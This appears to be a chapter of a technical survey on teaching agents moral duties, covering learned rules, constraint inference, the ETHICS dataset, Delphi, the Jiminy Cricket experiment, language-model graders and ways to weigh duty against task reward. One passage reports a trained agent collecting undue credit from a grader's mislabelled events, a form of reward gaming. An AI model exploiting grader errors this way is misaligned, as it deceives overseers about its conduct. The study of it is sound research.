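The program also helps ethicists notice what they have left out. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the numbers omit a relevant difference. If they omit one, the ethicists must add a duty or use finer degrees. They had to widen the scale for harm from 1 to 2 in each direction because of the hay case. In the bridge world, a judge might accept a robot that follows one pedestrian and condemn it for following another. If both cases had the same numbers, the program would report a contradiction, and the judge might then explain that the second pedestrian was much closer.

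Degrees would also let a principle account for urgency. Suppose, using invented scores, that rushing across the bridge is worse than waiting by 4 on the duty not to push. If the swimmer is tiring but safe for another minute, rushing is better for the rescue by only 1, and the judge says to wait. If the swimmer is about to go under, rushing is better by 4, and the judge says to go. From these verdicts, the program could learn that the robot should rush when that is better for the rescue by at least 2. A threshold of 3 or 4 would fit the verdicts equally well, so the judge would need to judge cases in between.

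Anderson and Anderson chose clauses over a weighted sum because they had proved in earlier work that fixed weights cannot capture the relationships between duties. The six driving cases don't demonstrate this, since weights of 2 for staying in lane and for preventing harm, and 1 for each of the other duties, reproduce all six verdicts.

To test the program, five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions so that their answers could be compared with those of the learned principles. The questions covered reminding patients to take medication, asking patients to reconsider refusing treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

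However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. Sixty per cent of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so a large part of the test measured whether other ethicists shared the original verdicts. Anderson and Anderson expect agreement to rise if the questions point more clearly to the ethically relevant features. It might, but the test would then no longer show whether ethicists pick out the same features unprompted.

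The disagreements were most common over whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. A delivery robot can't always follow that advice, because if it reaches a blocked bridge and somebody is drowning on the other side, waiting is also a decision.

### Limits from what people avoid

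What people avoid doing also shows what they think is forbidden. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume the designer already knows the task reward and wants to find the constraints, meaning the states, actions or features that the demonstrators had to avoid. If the demonstrators could have earned more reward by taking some route but never took it, a constraint probably stopped them.

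Their model assumes that people mostly choose trajectories with high returns but sometimes choose worse ones. With R(ξ) as the return of trajectory ξ, the probability of seeing a set D of demonstrations under a constraint C is

P(D | C) = product over all ξ in D of e^R(ξ) / Z(C)

where Z(C) is the sum of e^R over every trajectory that C allows. If any demonstration violates C, the probability is zero. The demonstrations are fixed, so a constraint can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most tempting alternatives without ruling out anything people did.

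Suppose that walking straight over an occupied bridge has a return of 2, waiting 1 and a long detour 0. With no constraint, the model gives a person a 24 per cent chance of waiting. If nobody may enter an occupied bridge, the chance is 73 per cent. When ten people in a row wait, their conduct is more than 50,000 times as likely with the ban as without it, which is strong evidence for the ban. Demonstrations can therefore help to teach prohibitions, although the absence of pushing is strong evidence only where pushing would have brought a higher return.

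The usual search, which *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as greedy, starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds whichever one most raises the probability of the observed conduct. In the example, it would add the ban on occupied bridges first. But a second ban, on detours, would make the ten people's conduct another 23 times as likely, although nobody thinks detours are wrong. Each demonstration makes anything people happen not to do look a little more forbidden, so the designer has to decide when to stop the search.

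Even a well-supported constraint may not be a duty. Scobee and Sastry count both legal and physical limits as constraints. In their example, a car never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates above 4 m/s² because its engine can't. They also tested the method on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Habit affects the formula in the same way as an obstacle or a law. If everyone in town keeps to the left of the bridge, the program may infer that the right side is forbidden. The designer can check by showing judges a recording of someone walking on the right and asking whether that person did anything wrong.

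The opposite error, missing a real rule, is more dangerous. Most duties still hold even though people sometimes break them. But the method requires a constraint to fit every demonstration, so a single shove in a thousand recordings is enough to stop it from learning "never push". Scobee and Sastry hope to relax this requirement in later work. Until then, judges would have to remove the breaches from the recordings first, and the method would no longer learn from conduct alone.

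Several papers extend the method to more realistic settings. Much of the early work assumed that the outcome of each action is certain, but a person who steps onto a bridge behind somebody else may or may not collide with them. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, allow for chance and estimate the demonstrators' tolerance for risk along with the constraints. That could help a designer decide how much risk of a push is acceptable, provided that the demonstrators were careful enough to serve as a guide. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) divides continuous motion into a table of states so that the method can work from observed human movements. The paper tests this approach on a simulated pendulum.

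Duties that depend on the past, such as promises, need a richer kind of rule. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz infer formulas of linear temporal logic from an agent's behaviour, partly because people can read such formulas. A program could then turn the formulas into a reward machine. But inferring duties from behaviour is even more prone to error here, because the formula "after every delivery, the robot eventually returns to the depot" may fit the same recordings and describe only a routine rather than a duty.

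### Moral weights from a few judgements

Children see only a small and confusing sample of adult moral decisions and still learn to judge new cases. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) proposes how they might do this. The learner assumes that people make choices by weighing their own welfare against that of others, and that the weight they give someone depends on their relationship with that person. The model's six principles concern oneself, relatives, members of one's group, people with whom one exchanges favours, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone.

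Each person's weight is the sum of the weights for all the relationships that apply to them. If a woman gives relatives a weight of 0.4 and people in general a weight of 0.1, her brother counts for 0.5 and a stranger for 0.1. The learner needs to work out only these few weights to predict how she will treat a cousin it has never seen her meet.

To find the weights, the learner uses Bayes' rule:

P(weights | choices) ∝ P(choices | weights) × P(weights)

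The first term on the right is high if the weights make the observed choices likely. The second gives the probability of the weights before any choices are observed. It is based on the assumption that members of a group have similar weights, scattered around a group average that must also be learned, so each person's choices are also evidence about everyone else in the group.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works for judges of the robot. Suppose the judges' penalties for entering an occupied bridge average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new judge gives a few answers that point to a penalty of 4, with a standard error of 1. Weighting each figure by its precision (one divided by the square of its spread) gives

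(2 / 0.25 + 4 / 1) / (1 / 0.25 + 1 / 1) = 2.4

The learner treats most of the difference as noise. After sixteen times as many answers with the same average, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the estimate rises to 3.6. Using the group's answers greatly reduces the data needed when judges are alike. But if the new judge is one of the few who use the bridge every day, the learner will underestimate that judge's objection until it has many more answers. The designer could reduce this problem by treating the bridge's users as a separate group.

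Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the account only in simulation. Their learner watched 20 artificial people in two groups make a total of 500 to 2,000 choices, such as whether to give up some welfare so that someone else would gain more. Most of the choices came from the learner's own relatives and group. The learner soon estimated these people's weights well but stayed very uncertain about the other group. Even 500 choices averages 25 per person, so the simulation doesn't show that a handful of judgements is enough.

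*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to real answers from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers fitted the model to eight answers from each person and used it to predict that person's next five. Its predictions improved as they added people, from 4 up to 128. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, since it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. The full model thus needed few answers per person, but with 128 people it had over a thousand in total. People also took longer over dilemmas where the model's predictions were less certain, much as the kidney judges were slower when they departed from their usual answers.

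Neither study concerned duties. Visitors to the Moral Machine choose who lives, but their answers do not show whether they think the car is required to spare that person. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do sketch a way to add prohibitions, by subtracting an amount from an action's value according to how badly it breaks a rule. A large enough benefit can still outweigh a prohibition of this kind.

### Rules compared with a fitted reward

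Explicit rules can be learned from very little data. In the bridge world, two corrections can be enough to learn both duties and their ranking, if the second comes when the agent waits at the bridge while somebody drowns. The driving principle was learned from six cases. A neural network fitted to comparisons would need far more. But much of the work on the rules was done before anyone judged a case. Someone had already specified which facts matter in the bridge world and which movements begin a rescue, and the driving cases came with a score for every duty. A reward that is a weighted sum of a few well-chosen features relies on the same kind of earlier work, and can also be learned from few answers.

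A simple model may lose little accuracy if the designer has chosen its features well. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) compares a neural network with a readable model of Moral Machine choices. The researchers identified principles that the readable model lacked, such as a preference for humans over animals, by examining dilemmas where its predictions were very different from the network's and less accurate. With six such principles added, the readable model predicted 77.1 per cent of choices, almost as many as the network. A designer could likewise fit a network to verdicts on the robot and use it to find missing rules, without training the robot on the network's scores.

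People can check rules before the robot acts on them. Anyone who reads the driving principle can see that its first and third clauses will clash when a car must leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian. To find the same clash in a neural network, a tester would have to think of that case and try it. Anderson and Anderson can also trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, so a critic can challenge the verdict behind it. This advantage shrinks as duties are added, since ten duties make 45 pairs that might need ranking.

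Rules and fitted rewards can also be combined. The robot could learn from corrections that it must rescue people, and from comparisons between rescues whom to reach first.

Cases that nobody foresaw are hard for all these methods. If a tree falls on the northern shore and pins a man beneath it, the robot carries on with its delivery, because its rules cover only people in the water and people on the bridge. A fitted network gives the scene a score, which may be sensible if the scene resembles one that people judged, and arbitrary if not. A Bayesian learner can measure the uncertainty in its weights, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that such a learner could ask people about ambiguous cases. But this uncertainty covers only the features it has, so if none of them records that the man is trapped, its estimate for him will be as confident as for any other pedestrian.

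## Using models of moral judgement as the source of reward

Nobody judged what the robot should do about the fallen tree, because nobody foresaw it, but many people have said of other accidents that one ought to stop and help. A model trained on many such judgements might produce a sensible verdict on the man under the tree, and a designer could use the model's score as the duty reward. This would take much less work than fitting a reward to verdicts on the robot's own runs, because the judges would never have to watch the robot. However, the verdicts would be about other people's conduct, mostly described very briefly.

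### What people judged

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. Paid online workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement.

About 25,000 examples concern duties. Some start from a role, such as a high-school teacher, who should give students feedback but should not let them cheat. Others start from a request, such as walking the dog, and the model has to decide whether an excuse is reasonable. A walk half an hour ago is a reasonable excuse, but the neighbours never walking their dog is not.

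Another 21,000 or so cover everyday morality, where the model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have done something. Nearly half of these are a sentence or two long. The rest are Reddit posts of up to six paragraphs, in which people describe something they did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement.

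Agreement in ETHICS is high because the researchers selected for it. Indian annotators later agreed with 93.9 per cent of the everyday-morality labels, which is reassuring only about clear cases. The dilemma in which one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge would probably have been filtered out. *JETHICS* (2025) applies similar categories to Japanese and includes nearly 8,000 items on roles and requests, so a designer in Japan need not rely on English speakers' judgements.

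The examples about duties are also of limited help in learning what fulfils a duty. The role examples cover which duties someone has, and the request examples cover when an excuse cancels one. A model could learn from them that a lifeguard should pull people out of the water, but little about whom to reach first or how far behind a pedestrian to stay, which is where Dargasz's agent and its judge disagreed.

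The best-known model of this kind is Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). According to Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026), the collection merges several earlier datasets, including the everyday-morality part of ETHICS, and uses templates to turn them into questions and answers. Delphi's verdicts depend partly on context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

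Delphi judged 92.8 per cent of unseen items from the Norm Bank correctly, against 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model of the time. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors who tried their own questions on Delphi's website easily obtained racist, sexist and even pro-genocidal verdicts, and that a disclaimer appeared within days. The article also reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but called spending $15 billion wasteful.

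Delphi was also weak on unlawful acts. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Jiang and colleagues as saying that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. An emergency may excuse it, and a delivery robot would need to distinguish the two cases. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of what people think, and argue that ethics also needs principles for rejecting widely held but unjust beliefs.

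### The Jiminy Cricket experiment

An early paper, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), tested whether a model of this kind could restrain a learning agent. It used 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens. The games reward progress through the story, largely regardless of whether the player acts morally. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2 per cent of the rewarded actions were immoral.

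A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scored 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95 per cent of the time. Sagar notes in *Patronus* that later researchers nevertheless found the degrees inconsistent and dependent on the annotator.

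These marks measured the agent's conduct, and in the main experiment the agent did not learn from them. A language model proposed plausible commands at each step, and a network trained by Q-learning estimated the value of each. The moral verdicts came from RoBERTa-large, a language model that the researchers had trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS. They turned each command into a sentence by putting "I" in front of it, and the classifier scored how immoral the sentence was. If the score f(a) of command a passed a threshold, they subtracted a large constant from the command's value:

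Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − 10 if f(a) > 0.39, and Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) otherwise

Here c is the text of the game so far. A deduction of 10 effectively banned the command. The researchers chose 0.39 because at that threshold the classifier wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless commands.

For comparison, they replaced the classifier with an oracle that used the students' marks directly. They also tried replacing the ban with an ordinary penalty, subtracting 0.5 from the reward after each action judged immoral. The table gives averages over all 25 games, with five starting points in each. Harm is the sum of the degrees of the bad things the agent did to others in a run.

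| Source of verdicts | Use of verdicts | Harm per run | Game completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Classifier | Penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Classifier | Ban | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Oracle | Penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| Oracle | Ban | 0.13 | 3.52 |

When the ban used the classifier's verdicts, it reduced harm by 39 per cent on average, with reductions in 22 of the 25 games. With the oracle's verdicts, the same ban reduced harm by 96 per cent. The rule for acting on verdicts therefore worked well, and most of the harm that remained under the classifier came from its wrong verdicts.

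Some of those errors were moral. The classifier scored only 63.4 per cent on the harder of two ETHICS tests of everyday morality, where guessing would score 50. But its only input was the command, and "I open the valve" sounds harmless unless the reader knows that somebody is standing in the tank below. The students marked what actually happened in the game, so the oracle had information about the situation that the classifier lacked, and better moral training alone would not have closed the whole gap.

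False alarms did little damage here, because a text game usually offers plenty of other commands. If 2 in every 100 proposed commands are immoral and the classifier catches half of them, it bans one immoral command and about ten harmless ones. But the robot in the bridge world has only a handful of actions, and if the classifier wrongly bans pulling somebody out of the water, the ban causes a breach of duty.

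The rule also cannot make the agent rescue anyone, because it only lowers the value of commands that sound bad. An agent that leaves a man to drown types "go south", which sounds fine, rather than "ignore the drowning man". The harm score also misses this failure to help, because it counts the harm the agent does and gives no credit for help.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that their method made agents behave better without sacrificing performance. That holds for the agents they tested, but those agents completed less than 4 per cent of a game on average. The expert walkthroughs completed every game and averaged 14.12 points of harm, partly because some puzzles can only be solved by doing something bad. A more capable agent would face more of these conflicts between making progress and behaving well.

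The threshold helped. When the researchers instead subtracted an amount proportional to the classifier's score, harm rose to 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08 per cent. Raw scores from such models can be very odd. The 2020 ETHICS paper describes a model fitted to comparisons of how pleasant situations are, using the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model. It scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and everyone on Earth dying above a severe car accident. A threshold hides small errors like the first, but an agent that maximised the raw score would act on both.

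Nahian and colleagues did similar work in the same year, using what they called a normative prior. Their agent had a task reward and a second reward from a model that classified behaviour as socially normal or not, but their three text worlds had only 12 locations and no objects to handle. Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2022) replaced the classifier with Delphi. For the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, Pan and colleagues (2023) switched to choose-your-own-adventure stories and used language models to label most of the conduct, a job that had taken the students six months.

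### Grading against written principles

Designers can now use a general-purpose language model instead of training a special classifier. They give the model a written principle and a record of what the agent did, and ask it whether the agent complied. Anthropic popularised the approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks which of two replies better follows a written principle, and a reward model learns from those choices.

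For the robot, a program would first turn the run into text, such as "Step 12: a woman falls in by the pier. Step 13: the robot moves west." The grader could then check the run against a rubric, a list of separate requirements:

- the robot starts towards a person within two steps of the fall
- it goes first to whoever has been in the water longest
- everyone gets out alive
- it pushes nobody

If each item is worth one point, a run that meets the first three and pushes a bystander scores 3. A run that starts late and goes to the nearest person first, but gets everyone out and pushes nobody, scores 2. A rubric that adds up points therefore has the same fault as a weighted reward. The designer can avoid this by treating failure on some items, such as the last, as a breach regardless of the total score.

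With a rubric, people can read the standard, and a designer can change it without collecting thousands of new answers. But somebody still has to know what to include. If the principle is only that the robot should rescue people in the water, a grader would fill in the missing detail from its training and would very likely approve the nearest-first rescues that Dargasz's judge rejected. The second item on the list above was added because a judge objected to actual conduct, and more items would have to be found the same way.

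Sagar tested such a grader on an agent's conduct. He gave Qwen3-14B, an open language model, the description and surrounding text of each marked event in five of the Jiminy Cricket games. The instructions defined five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity), which some psychologists use to analyse morality. The model labelled each event with the foundations it upheld or violated. Sagar ran the model three times and took the majority answer.

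The three runs agreed closely, averaging 0.85 for harm and above 0.92 for everything else on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. But when Sagar checked 150 of the final labels himself, he fully agreed with 70.7 per cent, partly disagreed with 10.0 per cent and found 19.3 per cent entirely wrong. A grader can make the same mistake on every run, so agreement between runs doesn't show that its labels match people's judgements. The check was also done by only one person, who had designed the labels.

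The model repeatedly mistook one game's warnings about danger for acts of care by the player, and one of the trained agents collected a lot of credit for them. Apart from this, the agents that Sagar steered with the labels did about a third as much wrong, per percentage point of the game completed, as an agent with no steering. However, Sagar also used these labels to score the agents, so the result shows that the agents followed the labels but not whether people would approve of their behaviour.

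The 2021 classifier also looks less effective when Sagar's labels are used. Agents scored 0.10 for wrongdoing per point of progress with its ban and 0.09 without it. The choice of games explains part of this, because in the original results the ban reduced harm in these five games by only about 16 per cent. Still, the apparent benefit of a moral model can depend a good deal on who or what scores the agents.

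### Moral verdicts without human labels

Alizadeh and colleagues go further and use neither written principles nor human labels. They start from the idea that a language model learns a great deal about morality from its training text, and that a designer only needs to elicit it. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, comes from earlier work on other subjects.

The program begins with a few statements, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels them true or false at random. It then repeatedly proposes labelling a new statement or changing an old label. It keeps changes that make it easier for the language model to predict each label from the others, and it removes contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A. It occasionally accepts a change for the worse to avoid getting stuck. The final labels can serve as training data.

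These labels matched the human ones at least 81 per cent of the time on a sample of 2,024 Norm Bank items, for all four language models the team tried. On the parts of ETHICS about duties and justice, agreement rose from about 58 to 80 per cent for a small Llama model, and from just under 80 to 94 per cent for a large one. The small model did much worse at judging which of two situations was more pleasant, with about 60 per cent agreement.

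To build a reward model, the team then used the method to label 4,000 examples, trained a first model on them, used that model to label the rest of a set of about 199,000, and trained the final model on the whole set. The final model gave the right verdict on 71.3 to 75.4 per cent of held-out Norm Bank items, which the team describes as close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. A chat assistant trained with the final model won 71.7 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-labelled version, but the paper does not explain who or what judged them.

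These figures need some discounting because both datasets had been public for years, so the language models may have been trained on some of the answers. A set of labels can also be coherent without being about morality. Labelling acts by whether they are illegal, for instance, might be as coherent as labelling them by whether they are wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods based on consistency alone often picked out irrelevant features, and that this one works only if the model already has a strong grasp of the concept. Only human labels can show whether the method found the right concept, and the team used them to test it.

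A reward model that misjudges one in four short everyday statements is also a poor basis for training. If the model rewarded a breach of duty, the robot would repeat it thousands of times, whereas a wrong verdict in a test counts only once.

### How graders differ from people

If a grader's errors were random, a designer could average them away over many cases. Several known errors lean in one direction.

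Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that language models advising on moral dilemmas have a stronger bias towards inaction than people do. A grader with this bias would tend to approve of the robot waiting at the bridge when people would want a rescue. This is a particular problem for robots because, in Malle and Scheutz's dilemma, people blamed a robot more for inaction than for a sacrifice. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording. A designer can test for this by asking the grader both whether the robot should wait and whether it should go. If it answers "no" to both, its answers are unusable.

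Other biases come from the language model on which a reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a reply to prompts about values, then used psychologists' word lists to classify the highest-scoring ones. Reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open language models, favoured different values. The researchers traced the differences to the original models, before anyone had trained them on human preferences. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

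Two designers could therefore fit reward models to the same verdicts from the same judges and still get different standards. Running graders from two model families would reveal some of these differences, and the cases where the graders disagree are good ones to send to the judges. But if both families were trained on similar text, they may share a bias, and their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

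Graders can also react more to the wording of a description than to what it describes. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects a call to shoot immigrants but accepts a suggestion to donate a boat so that they can go home. For the robot, the program that writes the record chooses the wording. "The robot shoves the man off the bridge" and "the robot continues south, and the man is now in the water" may describe the same step, and the second is closer to what a simulator would print.

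Finally, a grader may apply a duty unequally. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether language models would affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 groups, such as refugees, Catholics or tall people. Ordinary chat models failed in 9.85 per cent of cases on average, and the models with self-generated labels failed in 4.1 per cent. A test for the robot could use one recorded rescue and change only the description of the person in the water. Any change in the verdict would be a fault, unless the judges had said the difference mattered.

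### When a grader can stand in for the judges

Graders are most reliable in clear cases that people often write about. A good one will mark pushing a pedestrian into a river as wrong, and may well recognise that a man under a tree needs help. It is less reliable on what fulfils a duty in a particular place, because few people have written about how closely a delivery robot may follow someone across a bridge. When duties conflict, the human judges may be divided, and the grader would have to detect that. The models trained on ETHICS could not do this well. Given one contentious and one clear-cut scenario, they were more uncertain about the contentious one only 56 to 69 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Today's models may do better, but a designer should check before relying on a grader to hand over difficult cases.

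To check a grader, the designer collects human verdicts on a sample of the robot's own conduct and compares them with the grader's. Overall agreement can mislead, because if 2 per cent of runs contain a breach, a grader that approves of everything agrees with the judges 98 per cent of the time. The designer should therefore measure separately how often the grader misses a breach and how often it objects to acceptable conduct.

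The sample also has to be large enough. With n cases and an agreement rate of p, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With Sagar's 150 labels and 70.7 per cent agreement, the margin of error is 7 percentage points either way. If agreement is near 90 per cent, about 400 cases reduce the margin to 3 points.

Missed breaches need a stricter test. If a grader misses 1 breach in 100, the chance that it catches all of 300 breaches is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A designer who sees no misses in 300 can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is below 1 per cent. But at a rate of 2 breaches per 100 runs, finding 300 would mean judging about 15,000 random runs. Staging breaches in the simulator and having people confirm them takes less work. The designer shouldn't take the breaches only from runs that the grader has flagged, because that sample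 would leave out every breach it missed.

The standard for passing should depend on how consistently people judge the same case. A judge who gives their usual answer to hard cases 85 per cent of the time would appear to disagree with a perfect grader in 15 per cent of them, or in about 6 per cent if the designer takes the majority of three independent answers. With three answers each, 400 acceptable runs and 300 breaches need 2,100 answers. That is a lot of judging, but training may require a verdict on each of many thousands of runs.

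The check holds only for conduct like that in the sample, so as the robot's behaviour changes during training, the designer needs new human verdicts, especially on the runs with the highest scores. The results may also differ by question. If the grader matches the judges on pushing but not on the order of rescue, the designer can use it for pushing and leave the order of rescue to the judges.

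## Training the agent when duty and task compete

A robot trained with a duty reward, whatever the reward's source, still has a task to do, such as delivering a package. Turning back for a drowning person delays the delivery, so the designer has to decide how much the duty should count relative to the task during training. The four main ways to do this each imply a different view of what a duty is.

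### Four ways to combine duty and task

Suppose a pedestrian is in the robot's way at the bridge. If the robot crosses at once, it delivers after four steps but has a 10 per cent chance of pushing the pedestrian in on the first step. If it waits for the bridge to clear, it delivers after eight steps and endangers nobody. A delivery earns a reward of 1, and a reward earned after n steps is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ. (Earlier examples did not discount the first step's reward. Discounting it here multiplies every return by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how the returns compare.) The delivery is then worth 0.66 if the robot crosses at once and 0.43 if it waits.

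The simplest method is a weighted sum. If V_T(π) is the average task return of policy π and V_D(π) is its average duty return, training looks for the policy that gives the highest value of

V_T(π) + w V_D(π)

where w is the weight on the duty. If a push has a duty reward of −1, the risk of crossing costs 0.1 × 0.9 × w, so the robot waits only if w is above about 2.5. This treats duty as one good among others, and a large enough task reward can pay for a breach. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that rewards come in degrees, whereas an action is either right or wrong. They conclude that rewards correspond more naturally to good and bad. In their analysis, an action is right if it belongs to the best policy, even if its own reward is negative. With a weight of 2, risking the push would therefore count as right.

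A limit keeps breaches out of the sum. Training looks for

the highest V_T(π) such that C(π) ≤ b

where C(π) is the average number of breaches per run and b is the limit. On this view, a duty is a boundary, and the robot owes nothing more once it is inside. A common training method is to start from a weighted sum, raise the weight while breaches exceed the limit, and lower it when they fall below. An average can hide a good deal, though. With a limit of 0.05 pushes per run, the best policy in the example is to cross at once in a random half of the runs and wait in the rest, which uses up the whole allowance. A pedestrian could fairly object to a robot that draws lots over whether to endanger her.

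Strict priority looks for

the highest V_T(π) among the policies with the highest V_D(π)

On this view, the task only settles what the duty leaves open, so the robot waits however small the risk.

A shield works on single actions. In each state s, the agent takes

the action a with the highest Q_T(s, a) among those in Safe(s)

where Q_T is its estimate of the task return and Safe(s) is the set of permitted actions. Duty is then a restriction on the options, and the agent never weighs a forbidden action against anything. If several prohibitions apply, Dargasz permits only the actions that are safe under all of them. Some shields remove the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, while others check its choice afterwards. One shield of the latter kind, which Dargasz attributes to Emery Neufeld, uses a theorem prover to check whether the chosen action complies with a set of written rules.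 In Dargasz's own version, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield passes on the highest-ranked safe one.

The shield's effect depends heavily on how the designer defines "safe". Under Dargasz's threshold of 0.8, a 10 per cent risk counts as safe, so the robot crosses. A shield alone also cannot make the robot start a rescue.

### The smallest weight that puts duty first

A weighted sum is the easiest of these to train with, since any ordinary learning algorithm can use it. Strict priority comes closer to what most people would expect when a life is at stake and the task is delivering a parcel. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to get the result of strict priority from a weighted sum by calculating how large the weight on the duty has to be.

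Their ethical reward has two parts. The agent loses 1 whenever it violates a norm, and it gains up to 1 for a praiseworthy action. A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The target is the ethical policy that does best at the task. They then look for the smallest weight w at which only such policies maximise

task reward + w × ethical reward

Their example is a game in which an agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which hurts another agent if that agent is standing there, or it can lose time by taking the garbage to a bin. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin has one of +1. Three policies are each best for some range of weights:

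| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm against hitting | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Always use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The method has three steps. It first finds every policy that is best at some positive weight, a set known as the convex hull. From these it picks the two with the highest ethical returns, and then it solves for the weight at which the more ethical one draws ahead:

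0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, so w > 7

A graph shows why two policies are enough. Plotted against w, each policy's total is a straight line that starts at its task return and has its ethical return as its slope. The steepest line ends up highest as w increases, and the last line it overtakes is the next steepest in the set.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight always exists in a finite world if some ethical policy exists. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof about strict priority, because the method only has to get the best policy right.

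The guarantee no longer applies if training stops short of the best policy, and choosing the smallest weight makes this more likely to matter. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want the smallest weight to change the agent's original environment as little as possible. They use 7.1 in the game, which gives a total of 2.294 for always using the bin and 2.282 for merely obeying the norm. Their agent still learned to use the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes, but the game is tiny. In a larger world, a neural network could easily misjudge returns by more than the 0.012 gap between these totals. A weight of 14 would widen the gap to 0.84.

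The definition of an ethical policy is also demanding. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues recognise that some good actions go beyond the call of duty, yet they require their agent to always take the most praiseworthy action available. The middle policy in the table therefore doesn't count as ethical, even though it violates no norm. They concede that the definition may seem too restrictive but defend it as necessary for their guarantees. For a duty with latitude, such as helping either Ana or Ben, the definition would make an optional kindness a requirement.

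The researchers set moral dilemmas aside, arguing that if there are good arguments on every side, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But a robot in a dilemma still has to act, and the reward determines how. Suppose a push counts −1 and a rescue +1, both discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and the robot can save a drowning woman after five steps only by pushing a man off the bridge on the first. The ethical return is −0.9 + 0.59, or −0.31, so the robot leaves her to drown. Raising w, the weight of duty relative to the task, cannot change this, because w multiplies both amounts. The comparison between duties depends on numbers that the designer chose earlier.

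### How the weight depends on the set-up

An invented case shows what drives the weight in the bridge world. The robot is one step from its destination when somebody falls in far behind it, and delivering ends the episode. Delivering at once returns 0.9. If the robot instead turns back, it completes the rescue after eight steps and the delivery after sixteen, which returns

0.9⁸w + 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.43w + 0.19

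The rescue is the better choice only if w exceeds about 1.66. The weight has to be larger if the person is further away, so the weight used for the whole map must be large enough for the state where rescue requires the largest w.

The discount factor matters even more. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the weight needed for the same rescue to about 0.15, because the later delivery loses little value. Designers often choose the discount factor to make training work well, but changing it can make a previously safe weight far too small.

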